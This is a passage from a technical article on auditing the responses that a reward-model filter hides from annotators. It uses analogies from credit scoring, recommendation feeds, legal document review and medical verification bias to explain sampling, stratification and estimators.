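According to *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), a proper test of such a method compares models with and without the correction on a sample that includes people the lender would normally reject, along with their actual repayment records. To get those records, the lender must lend to a random sample of applicants, including high-risk ones. If it made 1,000 random loans of $1,000 and a fifth of the borrowers repaid nothing, it would lose $200,000 in principal. By contrast,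 Arabzadeh and colleagues paid about 24 cents per comparison, though expert annotators cost much more than crowdworkers.

In *Fighting Sampling Bias*, Kozodoi, Lessmann and Alamgir (2024) used data from a randomised trial that represented the whole population of borrowers. They tested a form of reject inference that limits the bias it passes on by adding estimated labels only for selected rejected applicants, but concluded that reject inference has "modest potential" to improve a credit model. They found it much more promising to correct for selection when evaluating models.

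The hidden error may have been larger than the modest gain suggests. Estimated labels come from what the lender already knows about approved applicants, so they may capture little of an error that only real repayments would reveal. Pace and colleagues' machine-made labels had the same limit.

Evaluation matters because lenders use it to choose between models. Suppose model X predicts repayment slightly better than model Y among approved applicants but much worse among the rest. A lender that tests only on approved applicants would choose X and then use it on all applicants. A labelling team makes a similar choice when it selects its next reward model by accuracy on pairs shown to labellers. If Kozodoi and colleagues' conclusion carries over, the team would gain more by using its first few labels for hidden responses to compare reward models than by adding them to a large training set.

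A lender's problem is harder than a labelling team's in one way. A loan has only one outcome, which may take months or years to learn, and nobody can run the same loan again, whereas several people can judge the same pair of responses within a day. But repayment is a matter of record, while a preference label depends on the annotator. A lender that accepts some applicants at random therefore learns the correct answer for those people, whereas a labelling team that selects responses at random gets only the annotators' opinions, including any bias they share.

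### Random videos in a recommendation feed

Recommendation services can explore with far less risk than lenders, because an unsuitable video wastes only a few seconds of someone's attention. KuaiRand, a public dataset from 2022, comes from the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which inserted randomly chosen videos into some users' normal feeds and recorded how those users reacted. Researchers can train a recommendation model on data from the normal feed and test it on the random videos. These include videos the app would rarely have shown to those users, so the normal logs barely cover them.

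As with the lender's small group of applicants, an unlucky first sample can shut out a good video. Suppose an app compares an established video, which 10% of viewers like, with a new one that 12% would like. If it shows the new video to 50 people, there is a 27% chance that four or fewer like it, which puts its estimated rate at 8% or lower. If that happens and the app always shows the video with the higher estimate, the new one never appears again.

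If the app picks one of the two videos at random for 1% of views, the new video gets half of those, or one view in 200. If four of its first 50 viewers liked it, it needs about 50 more viewers on average for its estimate to catch up, which takes about 10,000 views across both videos. If only two liked it, it needs about 150 more viewers, which takes about 30,000 views. Exploration therefore lets the app recover, but recovery takes longer when fewer of the first viewers liked the video.

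With 10,000 videos instead of two, random exposure would give each video only one view in a million, so reaching 50 viewers per video this way would take about 50 million views. A large app may have that many, but a labelling team that collects 1,000 comparisons per round does not. However, a label on one concise answer also changes the scores of other concise answers, so the team needs enough random labels for each type of response rather than for each individual response.

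Reactions in a feed are also harder to interpret than annotators' choices. People may like a video partly because it already has many likes, so earlier exposure can make it seem better than it is. They may also skip a good video because the topic doesn't interest them, and most randomly chosen videos will be on such topics. An annotator compares two answers to the same question and usually doesn't know how earlier annotators voted, so a random pair of responses is a better test of the ranking than a random video.

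## How an audit set measures what the filter hides

An audit set is a sample of candidates, drawn with known probabilities that don't depend on the reward model's score, that people label to measure the model's errors. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* that, for filters in general, labels on the responses a filter shows can't replace an audit set. For example, annotators in two projects could see the same responses and give the same labels, even though every hidden response is as poor as the reward model predicts in one project and better than the shown responses in the other. No calculation based on those labels can tell the two projects apart. A team can assume that hidden responses resemble shown ones, but it can't check that assumption without labelling some hidden responses.

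### Drawing and labelling the sample

In the earlier example, the policy writes eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts and the filter shows annotators the top two, which leaves 6,000 hidden. Suppose the team can afford 200 audit comparisons. It could proceed as follows:

1. Fix the reward model, the filter, the number of draws and the planned analysis before anyone labels an audit item.
2. List all 6,000 hidden responses and let a random number generator draw 200. Each response then has a propensity of 1 in 30, whatever its score.
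3. Pair each draw with the response that the filter ranked first for the same prompt.
4. Mix these pairs into the annotators' ordinary work, in random left-right order and without scores or ranks.
5. Record each draw's propensity and score, the versions of the policy and reward model, and features such as language, topic and length.
6. Compare how often people chose the hidden response with how often the reward model predicted they would.

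Pairing each sampled response with the top-ranked response to the same prompt tests the filter's actual decision. If a score threshold rejects every response to a prompt, the highest-scoring one can still be used for comparison.

If the team draws a prompt first and then one of its hidden responses, the responses can have different propensities. Under a threshold, one prompt may have two hidden responses and another six, so each response to the first prompt is three times as likely to enter the audit. The team can correct for this later if it recorded the probabilities. Labelling all six hidden responses to each of 50 prompts would produce 300 labels, but the estimates would usually be less precise than those from 300 separate draws because the labels would cover only 50 prompts.

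A single human choice against the reward model doesn't prove an error, because a response with a predicted 30% chance of winning should win 30% of the time. The team has to compare totals instead. About 65 of the 200 draws would be concise answers. If the reward model gives each a 30% chance against the top-ranked answer, it predicts about 20 wins. If people actually prefer concise answers 70% of the time, those answers will win about 45 times. Chance would normally move the number of wins by only about four in either direction, so a gap of 25 is strong evidence of an error. If the predictions for the other 135 draws match people's choices, the team also knows that the error is in the predictions for concise answers.

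### How many draws it takes

Some faults are recognisable from a single case, such as a correct answer scored far below a wrong one. If a share ε of the hidden set has such a fault, the chance that n random draws all miss it is (1 − ε)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the number of draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case:

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-\varepsilon)}$$

| Share of the hidden set with the fault | Draws needed |
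|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The same formula gives an upper bound on the fault rate when the audit finds no faults. After n draws without a fault, the team can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three. With 300 such draws, the bound is 1%, or 60 responses in a hidden set of 6,000.

The formula assumes a very large pool. In a hidden set of 6,000, a fault with a rate of 0.1% affects six responses. Finding at least one of them with 95% probability would still take about 2,360 draws without repeats, more than a third of the set.

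Finding even one fault raises the bound considerably. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari give an example in which a filter selects 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for review. The team draws 300 of the remaining 70,000 and wants a bound with 97.5% confidence.

| Relevant sentences found in 300 draws | Most that the filter could have missed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 853 |
| 1 | 1,287 |
| 2 | 1,668 |

Choosing items more cleverly can reduce the number of labels only so far. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number that holds even if the auditors choose each item based on earlier labels and may also label the whole shown set. To rule out 60 or more faults among 6,000 hidden responses, with a 5% risk of error in either direction, any method that works wherever the faults lie must label an average of at least 90 hidden responses when there are no faults. A simple random sample needs 293.

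These figures hold only if annotators recognise every fault they see. If they recognise only 80%, a fault with a true rate of 0.5% has an observed rate of 0.4%, and the number of draws needed rises from 598 to 748.

Measuring an error rate takes far fewer labels than guaranteeing good decisions. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) includes a baseline in which people check each decision with probability 1 − α, which keeps the error rate at or below α however bad the model is. To guarantee at most 5% wrong decisions this way, people would have to check 95% of all decisions.

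### Sampling the discard pile in legal review

Lawyers faced this problem before developers of language models did. A company in a lawsuit may have to hand over every relevant document it holds, and a keyword search or classifier selects the documents that people will read. Reviewers can check the unselected documents by reading a random sample of them. The share of unselected documents that are relevant is called elusion, and the check is called an elusion test. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) reports that a sample of 2,399 documents is enough to estimate elusion to within two percentage points with 95% confidence, and that this led to "an odd fixation on the number 2399".

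A review can miss many relevant documents even when elusion, the share of unread documents that are relevant, is low. Suppose a review finds 10,000 relevant documents and leaves a million unread. A sample of 2,399 unread documents contains 24 relevant ones, so elusion is 1%. But 1% of a million is another 10,000 documents, so the review's recall, the share of relevant documents it found, is only about 50%. Sampling error alone puts the number of missed documents between about 6,400 and 14,900, and recall between 40% and 61%. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) warns that samples of 385 or even 2,400 documents give only a coarse estimate of recall, which may identify a major failure but cannot guarantee success.

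A labelling team can make the same mistake with a rare type of response. If 100 of the 8,000 candidates are careful answers that express justified doubt, and the audit shows that at most 1% of the 6,000 hidden responses are of this type, the filter could still have hidden 60 of the 100. To estimate recall, the team also needs to know how many of these answers reached annotators. In the example with 100,000 sentences, Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also sample 500 of the selected sentences, and 100 of those 500 are relevant. This implies that at least 4,983 of the selected sentences are relevant, compared with at most 853 of those left out, so recall is at least 85%.

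### What stratifying buys

A simple random sample contains few cases of anything rare. If 120 of the 6,000 hidden responses are in Hindi, 300 draws will include about six of them, and finding no faults in those six can't rule out a fault rate of 39%. The team can instead divide the hidden set into groups, or strata, and sample each separately. If it draws 60 Hindi responses and 240 others and finds no faults, the upper bound on the fault rate would fall to about 5% for Hindi and rise only from about 1.0% to 1.2% for the rest.

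Stratifying by length would have a similar benefit if the reward model penalises concise answers. Stratifying by source model would show whether the filter favours one language model's writing, and stratifying by topic would show whether it rejects most answers to difficult questions. But combining every feature soon requires too many labels. Five languages, four topics, three length bands and three source models make 180 strata, and 598 draws from each would require more than 107,000 labels. A team can instead stratify by the one or two features it worries about most and record the others, so that every draw still provides information about all of them.

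If the team samples strata at different rates, it has to weight each stratum's error rate by the stratum's real size. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026) does this in an audit of labels for a cybersecurity benchmark. Reviewers rechecked 90 of 1,400 tasks on which two rounds of labelling by language models had agreed, and deliberately included more of the tasks marked as inconsistent. They found two errors, a raw rate of 2.2%. Both came from a stratum of 149 tasks, of which reviewers had checked 25, so the weighted rate was (149/1,400) × (2/25), or 0.85%. According to the paper, this rate isn't an upper bound, because strata where reviewers found no errors may still contain some.

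To estimate one overall rate precisely, the team can use Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. A stratum where half the responses have a fault would get about 3.6 times as many draws per response as one where 2% do. The team can estimate these fault rates with a pilot. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) used this approach to audit a language model's labels of LinkedIn records. Among 350 pilot records, reviewers found 62 misses and eight false positives, so the second wave went to records the model had not flagged.

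A small pilot can also misdirect the second wave. In one of that paper's tests with synthetic data, misses caused 12% of the total bias, but the estimate from a pilot of 400 records, only four of them misses, was 45%, with an interval from 12% to 80%.

### Weighting the few cases that people checked

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they evaluate a screening test. Patients with an abnormal result usually get a biopsy or another definitive test, while most patients with a normal result do not. Many missed cancers therefore never enter the data, and the test seems better at detecting cancer than it is. Researchers call this partial verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that a review of 112 studies in major medical journals found this bias in 54% of them.

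*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an example with 500 hypothetical patients. The weights in the table are inverse propensities, so each cancer found after a normal scan counts as ten.

| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Propensity | Cancers found | Weight | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
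| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 75% | 50 | 1.33 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 10% | 5 | 10 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. Weighting changes the estimate to 67 of 117, or 57%. The method of Begg and Greenes, which *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* extends to several tests at once, gives the same figure by filling in the missing cases. Five of the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans had cancer, which implies about 45 cancers among the other 360 patients with normal scans.

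Both calculations assume that the 40 patients resemble the other 360, which may be false if doctors ordered some of the biopsies because of symptoms. Random draws from the hidden set avoid this problem.

If experts judged the audit pairs and crowdworkers judged everything else, a difference in error rates between hidden and shown responses might come from the judges instead of the filter. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a similar problem in medicine, called differential verification bias, which arises when some patients receive a different reference test from the rest.

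Weighting also magnifies the effect of chance. If doctors had found two cancers instead of five among the 40 patients with normal scans, the corrected detection rate would be 77%. With one it would be 87%, and with none 100%. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected detection rate of 100%, which a single false negative would have reduced to 70%.

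Smaller propensities make the problem worse. Suppose that 100 of the 6,000 hidden responses have a recognisable fault, and that the team draws each hidden response independently with the same probability.

| Propensity | Average number of labels | Average number of faults found | Weight of each | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 600 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| 1% | 60 | 1 | 100 | 99 |
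| 0.1% | 6 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 316 |

The estimate is correct on average in every row. But at a propensity of 1%, the team finds no faults 37% of the time and otherwise estimates 100, 200 or more. At 0.1%, it finds none in about nine audits out of ten, and finding a single fault makes it estimate 1,000.

Which cases are labeled can matter more than how many. Cronin and Vickers simulated screening studies of 5,000 people in which the test's true accuracy was 0.750, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In one version, doctors checked 10% of people, with the probability rising from 6% for the lowest test results to 14% for the highest. After correction, 95% of the estimates fell between 0.677 and 0.820. In another version, doctors checked 60% of people but almost nobody whose test result was in the lowest 40%. The estimates then ranged from 0.552 to 0.819, despite six times as many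 labels. A modest audit sample spread across all of a reward model's scores would therefore be more useful than a large one concentrated near the top.

### Combining cheap scores with human labels

A team can often get a more precise estimate by adding cheap predictions for every hidden response. Suppose it wants to know how often people would prefer a hidden response to the top-ranked one. A language model judges all N pairs, and people judge a random sample of them. If g_i is the language model's verdict on pair i (1 if the hidden response wins and 0 if it loses), y_i is the human verdict and π_i is the propensity, the estimate is

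$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i+\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in \text{audit}}\frac{y_i-g_i}{\pi_i}$$

The first term is the rate according to the language model. The second uses the human labels to estimate the error in that rate. Suppose the language model prefers the hidden response in 12% of all 6,000 pairs. In an audit of 300 pairs, the model prefers it in 13% and people prefer it in 21%. The model's rate in the audit is eight points too low, so adding eight points to the 12% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

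Statisticians call this estimator doubly robust because it remains accurate if either the propensities or the predictions are right. In an audit, the team sets the propensities itself. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) notes that the estimator is then unbiased even when the prediction model is wrong, as long as the team fixes the propensities beforehand and draws each item independently. Prediction-powered inference is a closely related method whose basic version gives every item the same chance of a human label.

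The gain in precision depends on how often the language model agrees with people. If they disagree on 36 of the 300 audit pairs (12%), the estimate is about as precise as one from 404 human labels alone, by the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026). If they disagreed on 30% of pairs, adding the predictions would make the estimate less precise than using the 300 human labels alone. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) describes a standard solution, which multiplies the predictions by an adjustable weight λ. Setting λ to zero ignores the predictions, so a well-chosen value does at least as well as human labels alone.

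The human correction matters because a language model's judgments can be badly biased. In tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, language models chose the more flattering response about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. However, a correction for the whole hidden set may be wrong for parts of it. If the language model underrates concise answers and overrates flattering ones, the two errors may largely cancel in the total. The team therefore needs human labels on concise answers to estimate the rate for that group.

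Choosing audit items based on earlier labels requires different formulas. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying prediction-powered inference to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on previously observed preferences, though some recent extensions relax this assumption.

### Searching for faults on purpose

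Random audits are slow to find rare faults, so a team can also search for them directly. It could pay people for each good response they find that the reward model confidently scores too low. Someone who suspects that the model penalises expressions of doubt could write 20 pairs of answers and have evidence the same day. If that fault affected 0.1% of the hidden set, a random audit would need 2,995 draws to be likely to include one case. The team would have to pay only when other people agree that the response is good, or it would reward odd answers that the model was right to reject.

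Another method is to build counterfactual pairs, in which two responses differ mainly in one feature, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did for five features. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) applies the idea to software that scores job applicants. The audit neutralises features that may reveal a protected characteristic and checks whether the decision changes. Each check takes two runs of the scoring model and no human labels. Every flag comes with a case in which the decision changed, but the method misses the influence of any feature its designers didn't include. To audit a reward model this way, the team would also need human judgements, since a change in score is an error only if people disagree with it.

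User complaints are easy to collect and can reveal features that no designer considered. This is how Meta learned from live traffic that its models were answering Hindi prompts in English. But users see only the trained policy's responses, so they can't complain about a good response that the filter withheld during training.

None of these methods can estimate on its own how common a fault is, because how often people find it depends on how they search. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026), a study of reward predictions for robots, shows how large the distortion can be. A separate model ranked 310 candidates by the risk that a high predicted reward was mistaken. This fault appeared in 14 of the 62 riskiest candidates (23%) and in 23 of all 310 (7.4%). Checking the riskiest 62 found about three times as many faults as checking 62 at random would have, but a team that reported 23% as the overall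 error rate would have overstated it by a factor of three. The team would also have missed nine of the 23 faults.

The two approaches work well in sequence. If a paid searcher finds that the reward model underrates answers that express doubt, the team can draw a random sample of such answers from the hidden set and measure how often people prefer them. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe a related way to test filters, which is to take a random sample of relevant items, generate variants such as paraphrases, and count how often the filter rejects at least one variant of an item. The resulting rate is valid only for the kinds of variant the team chose to generate.

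### When audit labels stop being a fair test

Audit labels are attractive training data because they come from the part of the candidate pool that the reward model has learned least about. But once a model has trained on them, its accuracy on those pairs no longer measures its accuracy on the rest of the hidden set. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari extend this to any use of audit results in designing the filter. Even learning that a filter failed its audit gives the team information about where to improve it, so the revised filter needs fresh labels.

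Repeated selection has a similar effect. Suppose a team tests ten new reward models on the same 200 audit pairs and keeps the best. If all ten had a true accuracy of 70% and made independent mistakes, the winner would score about 75% by luck. One solution is to test only one version of the reward model on each audit set, then release the labels for training and draw a new set for the next version.

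A permanent audit set tests every new model on the same pairs, but it goes stale as the policy's responses change. Wang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?*, discuss systems in which a cheap model decides which tasks an expensive one carries out. They recommend regularly running a small sample of rejected tasks to estimate how many useful ones the cheap model rejects. To estimate what share of all tasks is useful, they would draw a pool independently of the cheap model's choices and repeat the estimate as the expensive model changes. They base the recommendation on a theoretical argument, not a test of different audit schedules. A labelling team could keep a small permanent set for comparing versions and draw a larger one each round to measure the current filter.

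Fresh draws don't help if the annotators share the reward model's mistake, because their choices will match its predictions and the audit won't reveal the mistake. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) runs into a similar limit with automatic checks of model outputs, where errors that seem plausible to every available reader remain unmeasured. A team can reduce this risk by including some questions with independently verified answers, or by asking specialists to judge a random part of the audit set. This only works for qualities that somebody can verify.

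An audit can also only find errors on responses in the candidate pool. If training has eliminated concise answers, even an audit of all 8,000 candidates would find no errors in how the reward model scores concise ones. Comparing candidates with concise answers from another source, such as an earlier policy, could reveal that the reward model penalizes concise answers, but it wouldn't give an error rate for the hidden set, which contains none.

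### An illustrative budget for 1,000 comparisons

No study has tested the split below. It is an illustration for a team that has 1,000 prompts with eight candidate responses each, can pay for 1,000 comparisons per round, and suspects that its reward model has blind spots.

| Use | Comparisons | How the team chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked | 300 | The two highest-scoring responses to each of 300 random prompts |
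| Uncertain | 250 | Pairs whose order an ensemble of reward models can't settle |
| Random | 250 | One random pair for each of 250 random prompts |
| Audit | 200 | Random responses that the filter would hide, each against the top-ranked one |

The budget includes top-ranked pairs because training will push the policy towards responses like these, so overrated ones do the most immediate harm. These pairs get less than a third of the budget because rules that pair likely winners did worse than random choice in experiments by Melikidze and colleagues. The uncertain pairs should correct errors where the reward model's scores are already uncertain, using fewer labels than random choice would. OpenAI's moderation team likewise combined high-scoring, uncertain and random texts.

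Random pairs help expose errors that the reward model makes with confidence. If each prompt has six long and two concise answers, 250 random pairs each round would include about 107 that compare a long answer with a concise one. The audit would add about 65 more, which the team could release for training after measuring the current model. Even with that delay, the two sources would provide about 450 such comparisons by the end of the third round, enough to outweigh the 400 old ones that support the penalty on concision. In the earlier example, reaching that point by showing only the top two answers took eight rounds.

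The team should draw the audit responses before it chooses anything else, so that the other selections can't affect them. If 200 draws contain no recognisable fault, the fault rate is probably below 1.5%. Three clean rounds would lower the bound on the average rate to 0.5%. When measuring differences in preference, 200 draws are enough to detect a large error about a common type of response but not about a rare one. A type that makes up 5% of the hidden set would appear about ten times per round, and its win rate would have a standard error of around 15 percentage points.

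The split should change with the results. If people choose one type of hidden response much more often than the reward model predicts, the team could devote the 250 uncertain comparisons to that type for one round, then draw a new audit set to check whether the gap has closed.
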